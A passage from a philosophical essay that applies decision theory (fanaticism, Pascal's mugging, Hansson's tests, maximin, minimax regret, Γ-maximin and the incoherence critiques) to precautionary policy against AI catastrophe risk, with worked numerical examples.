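10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> lives.

The danger would hardly justify a day's work on the first calculation but would justify almost any sacrifice on the second, even though both use the same probability and the same evidence about AI.

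### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite benefit v, there is some finite benefit V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because V only needs to be larger than v/ε.

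In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to save a person from malaria. Another would spend it on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy minds. Even if the donation had a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of making the difference, expected value would favour the research. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the same idea for disasters, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatical government would let a famine happen to avoid a small enough chance of a large enough catastrophe.

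Pascalian reasoning is hard to avoid, even though most people find it absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so you will almost certainly die that night.

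You can avoid this by refusing one of the trades, but then you must hold that at that point no reward, however large, could make up for a 0.1% lower chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timidity*. They call accepting the final ticket *recklessness*, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The only other way to avoid it is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

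One way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating as impossible anything less likely than one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. But with a cut-off like this, people would consider a one-in-9,999 danger and ignore a one-in-10,001 danger. The result also depends on how people divide up a danger. If a thousand separate accidents each have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city, someone who considers them one at a time will ignore them all, although together they have a chance of about one in a thousand.

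Another way is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If value has an upper limit, the value of an extra happy life may depend on how much happiness the universe already contains. Wilkinson points out that we might then have to find out how the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding which charity to support. We might even have to choose the safe option until we had done the research, despite knowing that we would prefer the risky one whatever we found. A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because it implies that beyond some point further victims hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas object that additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

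Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it, and that our intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one study, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. These mistakes show that people handle small probabilities badly, but they hardly show that people should let a chance of one in 10<sup>100</sup> decide what they do.

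### Several percent is not a tiny probability

Few decisions about AI depend on who is right about fanaticism, because most published p(doom) figures are between a fraction of a percent and several tens of percent. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's cut-off of 0.01%, although LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would fall below it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes the growing use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with a huge stake, a usage that would also cover the case for buying fire insurance.

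In Rendall's example of such insurance, one adviser puts the chance of your house burning down this year at one in 10,000 and another at one in 1,000. You think the first adviser is right with 60% probability and the second with 40%, so your overall probability of a fire is 0.046%. A policy worth $500,000 to you after a fire has an expected value of $230, more than its $200 premium. It is worth buying even though you think the pessimist is probably wrong and are almost certain that there will be no fire. An argument can therefore give extra weight to the worse forecast without being Pascalian.

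The charge does apply to someone who admits that the chance of an AI catastrophe is minute but insists that 10<sup>50</sup> future lives make preventing it urgent. An easy check is to count only people alive today. The safety requirement that would cause a million deaths and remove a tenth of the risk passed this check at any p(doom) above about 0.12%. An argument that fails the check may still be right, since future people may matter a great deal. But if the probability is also minute, its supporters have to defend something like fanaticism.

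### When each person changes very little

Even if p(doom) is 10%, a single researcher or donor can hardly change it. Gowers valued a 0.1% reduction at over eight million expected lives, but he was describing what mathematicians might achieve together. He was explaining why he had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026.

If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally to lowering the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each would lower it by one in a million and save 8,300 lives in expectation. If they all ignored effects of that size and did nothing, humanity would lose the whole benefit. A small share is therefore a bad reason to do nothing, provided that the shares add up. They may not add up if the reduction depends on one breakthrough that somebody else would have made.

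The weak point is the 0.1% itself. Gowers introduces it with an "if", and nobody knows how far better mathematics would influence what AI companies build. It helps to ask how large the effect would have to be. Wilkinson cites an estimate from 2019 that a charity distributing mosquito nets prevents one child's death for every $3,710. If a research programme cost $10 million, the same money could prevent about 2,700 deaths. To save as many people alive today in expectation, the programme would have to lower the probability of extinction by

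2,700 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 1 in 3 million.

That seems easy to achieve, but nobody could tell whether the programme had achieved it. Researchers who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% cannot detect a change of one in three million. They might not even know whether the programme had raised or lowered the risk, since a theorem that helps people understand AI could also help them make it more powerful.

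If we count 10<sup>50</sup> future lives, the necessary effect becomes so small that almost any activity might have it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this with a dialogue in a pub, where a stranger suggests that a descendant of Pascal should buy the stranger a pint. The stranger doesn't need magic powers, because everyday actions have an infinitesimal probability of affecting humanity's future. If an argument for funding research works equally well for buying a stranger a drink, its force comes entirely from the size of the future.

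This objection is much weaker when applied to governments and AI companies. A legislature may be able to reduce the risk by a large fraction by stopping the training of a dangerous model, as may a company by deciding not to train it. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term. Someone who argues for a treaty still has to show that it would work, but doesn't have to rely on a minute effect.

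### Jonas's version of the wager

A person who gives a p(doom) of 10% may have no good basis for it. In that case the problem is the figure, which should fail the checks on how the person arrived at it. Jonas is more open to the charge of Pascalian reasoning, because he gives no figure and says the possible loss is infinite.

Jonas likens his rule to Pascal's wager but adds that his version lacks Pascal's selfishness, since the bettor is protecting humanity instead of seeking a personal reward. That makes it more admirable but does not change the argument's structure. The Katholische Akademie in Bayern's lecture also constructs a wager for people with a moral motive, and the table of choices and rewards stays the same.

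Jonas has a better defence, which begins with an objection to Pascal. If there is no afterlife, a believer who sacrifices the pleasures of this life gives up the only existence there is. Compared with nothing, even a short life is infinitely valuable, so Pascal's bettor also risks an infinite loss. Jonas concludes that mere possibility cannot justify the bet. The bettor would need to believe that eternity is waiting, and would then no longer be betting. Jonas says his own principle avoids this objection because it forbids risking nothingness. People who follow it give up a possible improvement and keep what they have.

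This difference from Pascal is real when precaution only delays a benefit, such as a new medicine. It disappears when the precaution might itself destroy humanity, as air strikes on data centres might. Whoever orders the strikes is also risking humanity's existence, and by Jonas's own argument needs more than the mere possibility of an AI catastrophe to justify them.

Jonas also describes his principle as a duty to prefer being to nothingness rather than a calculation of advantages, so he can refuse to multiply an infinite loss by a tiny probability. But a prohibition needs a limit too, and he avoids the charge of Pascalian reasoning only because he requires a danger to be sufficiently well founded. His appeal to infinite loss adds nothing useful to that requirement.

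Rendall suggests treating human extinction as an enormous but finite loss rather than an infinite one, so that probabilities matter again. He reads Jonas's principle as a practical rule for people who want the best consequences. He thinks they will do better by ruling out all gambles with humanity's survival than by calculating the odds of each one. Jonas does call his rule "pragmatic" in the preface to *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Rendall would apply the rule only to a few apocalyptic dangers, such as thermonuclear war.

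This is a sensible fix, but people who adopt it can no longer say that humanity must *never* be at stake, because a practical rule can have exceptions. A finite loss is also not enough to avoid Pascalian reasoning, since Bostrom's mugger gets the wallet by offering a finite reward.

### When precaution could also lead to catastrophe

Pascal considered one God, but others are possible. There might be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to gain a reward. So if bare possibility is enough to justify believing, it also justifies not believing. The Philosophers' Magazine credits the 18th-century philosopher Diderot with an early version of this *many-gods objection*.

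The philosopher Neil Manson applied the objection to precaution. According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, he divides every version of the principle into three parts: a *damage condition* that specifies the harm, a *knowledge condition* that specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm, and a *remedy* that specifies what to do. The first two make up the trigger, and the third is the measure. In the version Manson calls the *catastrophe principle*, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere epistemic possibility.

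Manson objects that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. In his example, which Rendall reports, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, the depression brings militarist governments to power, and they start a nuclear war. The story is far-fetched, but nobody can rule it out, and under the catastrophe principle that is enough to forbid the cuts. The principle therefore both requires and forbids them. Similarly, if the bare possibility that AI will kill everyone is enough to require a pause, then a pause is also forbidden, because it could conceivably end in nuclear war.

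This contradiction refutes any rule based on mere possibility. A stronger knowledge condition can prevent it, but Turner and Hartzell warn that if the condition is too strong, the principle will no longer apply where the science is uncertain, which is where people need it. The criteria for a grounded possibility are meant to fall between these extremes. Turner and Hartzell also object that Jonas never says how much more weight the prophecy of doom deserves. This matters most when there is good evidence that both the activity and the precaution could be disastrous.

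### Hansson's two tests

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way to handle opposing possibilities without estimating their probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) examines the debate about nanotechnology, in which critics feared that self-replicating machines would replace humanity, while enthusiasts hoped for the end of major diseases. Hansson calls an argument of the form "A can lead to B, and B would be terrible, so we should not do A" a *mere possibility argument*.

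Mere possibility arguments are sometimes good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. But people can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action, or doing nothing, might cause a quarrel that eventually leads to a war.

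To sort them, Hansson first asks whether A could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that is at least as important. In his 2005 paper he calls this the test of alternative effects, although *test of opposite effects* is clearer. For example, armies might use flying robots the size of insects to attack, which is an argument against developing them. But armies might also use them to gather intelligence, and war might become less likely if countries knew more about each other's forces. The critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too. Hansson doesn't settle the matter, but the test is useful because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

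He then applies the *test of alternative causes*, asking whether B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful new technology might do that, including whatever governments would fund instead. So this fear is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

The pistol warning passes both tests. No possible benefit of pulling the trigger compares with the visitor's life, and he is unlikely to be shot if he puts the pistol down. Few warnings about technology are so one-sided, because giving up a technology usually means giving up something that could save lives.

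Two details of the tests help to answer Manson. First, an opposing possibility defeats an argument only if it is at least as plausible, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. The possibility that cutting emissions leads to war fails this condition, because scientists have a well-supported account of how greenhouse gases cause harm, and nothing comparable supports the story about war. Second, Hansson says that two equally plausible and equally important possibilities cancel out, which removes the reason for precaution but doesn't justify the opposite action.

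One objection is that opposing possibilities hardly ever cancel out exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that refusing to pay the mugger was as likely to save lives as to end them. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. If the stakes are large enough, an expected-value maximiser should act on even that slight difference. Rendall raises the same problem with television broadcasts, which might attract aliens who would destroy the Earth or save it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were equally likely, and he refuses to dismiss the question just because people are used to television.

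Hansson's tests do not solve the problem in theory, because they treat possibilities as equal when people cannot tell which is more likely. In practice that is reasonable. A government with no evidence of a difference in likelihood cannot base a policy on one, even if there is one, but it can pay for research to look for such evidence.

### Could delaying AI leave another catastrophe unprevented?

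Opponents of a delay sometimes argue that it could itself be disastrous, because AI might have prevented a pandemic, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. In its simplest form, this is a mere possibility argument against delay, and both of Hansson's tests apply to it.

Delay could instead prevent the catastrophe that its opponents fear. An AI system that can design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. A delay might give governments time to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders before such systems are widely available.

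The catastrophe might also happen even if AI is not delayed. A pandemic could begin before the AI was ready, or spread in spite of it. Other technologies might also prevent the catastrophe. Hansson discusses the hope that nanotechnology will make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. He says that without a credible outline of how it would do so, this hope supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular. Astronomers already track asteroids with telescopes, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Someone who says that we need superintelligence to protect us from asteroids similarly has to explain what it would add.

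An argument from mere possibility fails whether it is for or against delaying AI, because "AI could kill everyone" and "AI could save everyone" cancel out unless one of them has better support.

A more specific version is harder to answer. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would end every other threat to humanity's survival on the day it arrived. Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, for a 10% chance of human extinction per century. That figure was closer to a modelling assumption than a finding, but it will do for an illustration. If the danger is constant, a five-year delay leaves humanity exposed to a risk of

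1 − 0.9<sup>5/100</sup> ≈ 0.0053, or about half a percentage point.

The delay therefore improves humanity's chance of survival if it lowers the probability of extinction through AI by more than that. To support the delay on these grounds, someone who puts that probability at 5% has to believe that five more years would remove about a tenth of it. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% should oppose the delay, because even eliminating the risk from AI would not be enough. If AI would end only half of the other threats, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about half as much.

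In this form the argument no longer rests on mere possibilities. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the other threats are, how much AI would help and what researchers would do with five more years, and they can look for evidence on each point. If they have no usable figures but good evidence that either course could lead to catastrophe, Jonas's axiom forbids both courses and gives no reason to prefer one.

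### Questions for a suspect argument

Anyone who suspects that an argument for or against precaution is Pascalian can put these questions to it:

1. *Does it still work if only people alive today count?* If it doesn't, and the probability is minute, whoever makes it has to defend fanaticism.
2. *How much would this particular decision change the probability?* The answer needs its own evidence, and a large p(doom) doesn't provide it.
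3. *Would the argument be just as strong if all the evidence for the danger disappeared?* If so, the size of the stake has replaced the evidence.
4. *Could the proposed action cause a comparable catastrophe?* If that is at least as plausible, the argument fails. If the opposing story has much weaker support, it is no reason to drop the precaution.
5. *Is the feared outcome just as plausible whatever we decide?* If so, it should not affect the decision.

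## Choosing a decision rule that fits what is known

An argument for precaution can rest on good evidence and avoid Pascalian reasoning, yet leave open whether a particular precaution is worthwhile. That depends on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how much is known about the odds. To compare the main decision rules, suppose a catastrophe would cause L = 10,000 units of harm, in whatever unit the decision-maker uses. A precaution costs C of the same units and halves the probability p of the catastrophe.

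### One catastrophe and two prices

Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + 0.5pL. A decision-maker who maximises expected value therefore takes the precaution if

p > C ÷ (0.5L).

The threshold is 0.02%, or one in 5,000, if the precaution costs 1 unit, and 2% if it costs 100 units. We can compare these thresholds with two of the estimates discussed earlier, the superforecasters' median (rounded to 0.4%) and Hubinger's 10%. The estimates cover different periods, but for this example we will treat them as estimates of the same probability.

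| Cost of precaution | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.4% | 40 | 21 |
| 1 unit | 10% | 1,000 | 501 |
| 100 units | 0.4% | 40 | 120 |
| 100 units | 10% | 1,000 | 600 |

If the precaution costs 1 unit, both forecasters should buy it, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about p(doom) to make this decision. If it costs 100 units, only Hubinger should buy it. At that price, they have to settle whether the probability is above 2%, even if they agree entirely about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

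So a cheap precaution needs only a grounded possibility that isn't too improbable, while a costly one needs an estimate of the probability. Some well-grounded possibilities are extremely improbable. For example, the chance that a dinosaur-killing asteroid will hit the Earth this century is one in a million, which is too low to justify even the 1-unit precaution. Anyone who supports a cheap precaution against AI catastrophe has to believe that the catastrophe is more likely than that.

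In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends a similar method, *breakeven analysis*, for regulators who know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it pays for itself even at the bottom of the range, so regulators don't have to estimate where in the range the benefits will fall.

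If the 1-unit precaution removed only a hundredth of the danger instead of half, its threshold would rise from 0.02% to 1%, and the two forecasters would again disagree about whether to take it. The case for a precaution can therefore depend on a disputed probability even when its budget is tiny.

### Why larger stakes lower the threshold

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 100,000 units instead of 10,000, the 100-unit precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.2%, and both forecasters would support it. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

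One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about one in 100.

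Price thinks the standard should be much stricter when all of humanity is at stake. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

That limit would be difficult to apply. Airlines can measure their accident rate because they operate millions of flights, but nobody could show that an AI project had met a standard of one in ten million. The limit also ignores the burden of meeting it. Even a very small probability of catastrophe can justify investigating a warning, since that takes little effort. A worldwide moratorium to prevent the same catastrophe needs a higher probability because it is far more burdensome.

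Price's principle is more useful for deciding who has to prove what. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. Price objects that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the confidence that such high stakes require. To reject the 1-unit precaution in the worked example, someone has to be confident, after allowing for the chance of being wrong, that the probability is below one in 5,000 and not merely that it is low.

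But people who raise the alarm still need evidence. Price's evidence is that leading AI scientists share the concern, and he answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. He accepts that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but thinks that people who must choose have nothing better to work with. His principle therefore follows from expected-value reasoning with rough probabilities, and does not help someone who has no idea of the odds.

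### Why maximin rejects the precaution

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can be applied without probabilities. In the worked example, cautious people who follow it would refuse the precaution, even though the rule sounds natural for them.

Without the precaution, the worst outcome is the catastrophe, a loss of 10,000 units. With it, the catastrophe can still happen, and the precaution adds 1 or 100 units to the loss, making it 10,001 or 10,100. Under maximin, the decision-maker would therefore reject the precaution, even if it added only 1 unit to the loss and cut the probability of catastrophe from 50% to one in a billion, because the catastrophe would still be possible.

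If the precaution were certain to prevent the catastrophe, the worst outcome of taking it would be the loss the precaution itself imposes. Someone following maximin would then accept a loss of up to 9,999 units, even if the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The rule therefore leads people to accept almost any loss for a precaution that is certain to work, while refusing excellent precautions because they might fail.

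The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but might also be unnecessary or useless, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is a dead lake and contaminated water, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson regards that as the precautionary choice, since precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Most people who cared about the lake would probably disagree, because the treatment might save it and its side effects are much less serious than the lake's death.

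*Minimax regret* handles such cases better. For each possible situation, the decision-maker works out how much worse each option would turn out than the best option available in that situation. This difference is the regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With a precaution that costs 100 units, the figures are:

| | Precaution prevents the catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
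|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with precaution | 100 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Loss without precaution | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Regret with precaution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regret without precaution | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 100 with the precaution and 9,900 without it, so the decision-maker should take the precaution. The extra 100 units lost when the catastrophe happens anyway no longer determine the choice.

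This rule is closer to what people usually mean by precaution, but it has a serious fault. The decision-maker would pay any price below 5,000 units, half the cost of the catastrophe, however unlikely the precaution was to make the difference. Someone with no idea of the odds might accept that, but someone with good reason to think the precaution will almost certainly make no difference should use that information, and the rule doesn't let them.

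### When the worst case should decide

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. Gardiner, who requires that feared outcomes be "realistic", defends it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used maximin in a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

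Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options, in a passage that Sunstein quotes. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second, because the chance of an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might choose the first.

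Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But people can know something about a probability without having a reliable figure. Someone who can defend the claim that the probability of such harm is above 0.02% knows enough to justify the 1-unit precaution without maximin.

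Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and whether a particular route to it is realistic depends on the mechanism and the evidence. Whether we care little about the benefits AI might bring is a harder question. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A patient whose disease AI might help cure cares about those gains.

Whether people could accept losing the benefits a precaution rules out depends on the measure. Testing a powerful model for an extra month delays its benefits by a month, which most people could accept. An indefinite worldwide moratorium might deprive several generations of them. Gardiner argued that climate change meets this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Supporters of a precaution against AI need a similar argument for their particular proposal.

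According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred offers a way around this by interpreting the condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. On that reading, AI could meet the condition however great its benefits. But the reading gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, which is a much stronger commitment than Gardiner's and needs its own defence.

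Gardiner's conditions, as Daniel Steel lists them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), also require the precaution to assure that the catastrophe will not happen. This matters because maximin rejects a precaution that only halves the danger, as the worked example shows. A company that cancels the training of a model removes any danger from that model but not from its competitors' models. Very few proposals for AI would do more than that.

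Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's argument can apply to real policy at all. Rawls could stipulate a single decision-maker with two well-defined options. Climate policy involves many governments, nobody knows in detail how to run the world's energy systems without emissions, and strict rules in one country may drive polluting industries to another. AI policy has similar problems. If a country stopped the training of powerful models, developers might move elsewhere, and the country would have borne the burden of a precaution that did not work.

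Earlier uses of maximin are not encouraging either. Gardiner saw a reasonable case for applying it to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date. A danger can seem to meet the conditions for maximin because people know little about it, then stop meeting them as they learn more.

Maximin is therefore the right rule for only a small part of AI policy. It suits a decision-maker who can eliminate one identifiable danger by giving up something of little value, such as an optional experiment that might release a dangerous system.

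### Harsanyi's and Sunstein's objections

The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975), a critique of Rawls. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires taking a flight. Under maximin, this person should stay, because the worst outcome of staying is a bad job and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let such an unlikely accident decide the matter. Economists often express this objection by saying that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would refuse any chance of a worse outcome, however large the possible gain.

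The example does not refute Gardiner, because airlines' safety records provide reliable probabilities and the traveller cares about getting a better job. Sunstein also rejects the charge of infinite risk aversion when the probabilities are unknown. A traveller who refuses a one-in-ten-million chance of death in return for a much better life is extraordinarily risk-averse, but it may be sensible to refuse to fly in an untested aircraft when the traveller has no idea whether the chance of a crash is one in ten million or one in two.

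Harsanyi's followers can reply that people can always form a personal probability, however little they know. The economist Milton Friedman thought we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers also reveal subjective probabilities. That doesn't mean the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should act on their estimates.

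Someone with no evidence about the odds could treat every outcome as equally likely. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%, and the precaution in the worked example is worth up to 2,500 units. But if we split "no catastrophe" into "AI brings great benefits" and "AI changes little", each of the three outcomes gets a third, and the precaution is worth only about 1,667 units, even though the danger is the same. Sunstein calls this method essentially arbitrary.

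In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, although he finds it attractive under certain conditions. In his later paper, he imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other dangers that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If the society spent whatever it took to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address the dangers that are 90% likely.

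This is a strong objection to anyone who considers AI in isolation. A health ministry that applied maximin to AI, engineered viruses and solar storms in turn could run out of money before buying any vaccines against ordinary diseases. Gardiner could answer that such large sacrifices violate his condition about gains. But then his rule applies mainly to easy cases, as both Steel and Sunstein point out. If a precaution is certain to work and costs almost nothing, nearly every decision rule favours it, so agreement about such cases does not show which rule people should follow when precaution is expensive.

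Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what we would lose by avoiding it. People can often give rough answers to both questions without knowing any probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. His conclusion is more cautious than his remark about a terrible idea might suggest.

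### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare. More often, people can defend a range but no single figure within it. Suppose a government has good reason to believe p is between 0.4% and 10%. The 1-unit precaution is still worth taking anywhere in that range, but the 100-unit precaution is worth taking only if p is above 2%.

One cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest *worst expected loss*. With or without the precaution, the expected loss is highest at p = 10%. It is 1,000 units without the precaution and 600 units with it, so under this rule the government should take the precaution.

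Decision theorists call this rule Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). Unlike plain maximin, it has the government compare expected losses instead of worst outcomes, so the government can account for how much the precaution reduces the probability of catastrophe. Wrongly skipping the precaution would also be worse here than wrongly taking it. If the true probability is 0.4%, taking the precaution increases the expected loss by 80 units, but if it is 10%, skipping it increases the expected loss by 400.

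However, only the upper end of the range matters in this example. With an upper bound of 10%, the government should pay up to 500 units for the precaution. Raising the bound to 50% raises that limit to 2,500, even if nobody has learned anything about whether the lower estimates are right. A pessimist who adds an extreme figure to the range can therefore control the decision, and a credible upper bound is hard to find for AI.

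A less pessimistic government could use a version of a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz and give some weight to both ends of the range. If w is the weight on the higher expected loss and 1 − w is the weight on the lower one, the government should take the 100-unit precaution when

1,000w + 40(1 − w) > 600w + 120(1 − w),

which is true if w is greater than one sixth. So a government that gives the worse end of the range even a fifth of the weight should buy the precaution. The weight expresses how cautious the government wants to be, and unlike p(doom) it is not a claim about AI. Voters and legislators can reasonably decide it without pretending to know the odds.

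A government could also accept that the evidence does not settle the matter. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that the less people know, the fewer options they can rule out. On this view, a government with a probability range of 0.4% to 10% may reasonably accept or reject the precaution if it costs 100 units, but cannot reasonably reject it if it costs 1.

### Are precautionary rules incoherent?

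Critics often call precautionary principles incoherent, but they make two different charges. One is that the strongest versions of the principle would also forbid the precaution. Sunstein makes this objection in *Precautions & nature* (2008), as does Manson.

Requiring a minimum of evidence helps, but Steel shows that it does not fully solve the problem. If the evidence that a precaution would cause harm meets the same standard, the principle still both requires and forbids that precaution. Steel's answer is *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

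Bombing data centres to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail the test of consistency if there were also a grounded possibility that it would start a nuclear war that ended humanity. Steel makes a similar point about preventive war, using the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as his example. An agreement on inspections might pass the test, and efficiency would then require the cheapest form of inspection that met the government's safety target. The government has to set that target before comparing costs, because otherwise the cheapest precaution would usually be one that did little to reduce the risk.

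Proportionality prevents the principle from contradicting itself, but it does not always settle what to do. If every available precaution is as dangerous as the AI, none passes the proportionality test, and the government has to decide some other way.

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes the other charge in "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent" (2006), where he argues that the principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements for making decisions. Boyer-Kassem sets out Peterson's premises and disputes three of them in "Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?" (2017).

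Peterson starts from a weak version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks all its supporters should accept. If two acts could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes (ones bad enough for the principle to apply), and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should prefer the other. He adds a trade-off condition, which says that if non-fatal prospects get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for it. He also assumes that people can rank all their options, and that they never prefer an option whose outcome is no better than another's in any situation.

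The conflict is easiest to see in the worked example, though Peterson's proof does not need numbers. For someone who maximises expected value, cutting the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point is worth exactly 100 units, because

0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

This person is indifferent between a policy and a safer one that costs 100 units more. But if a difference of one percentage point is enough, someone who follows the precautionary principle must prefer the safer policy. Nobody can be indifferent between the two policies and also prefer one of them, so Peterson concludes that the precautionary principle must be rejected.

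Boyer-Kassem replies that supporters of the principle never accepted the trade-off condition. They think some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so a proof that assumes the opposite gives them no reason to change their minds. He also argues that Peterson's version of the principle is badly designed, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose one way of repairing a nuclear power plant has a 10% chance of killing the repair team, while another could kill them in four ways, each with a 5% chance. If at most one of these accidents can happen, the second method is twice as dangerous, yet Peterson's version favours it.

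Peterson and Boyer-Kassem both held their positions, Peterson in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) and Boyer-Kassem in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart has since strengthened Peterson's case by proving similar results for decision-makers who cannot compare all probabilities or all values. One example is a government that cannot say whether slowing AI research would help to prevent extinction or mainly delay better lives for millions.

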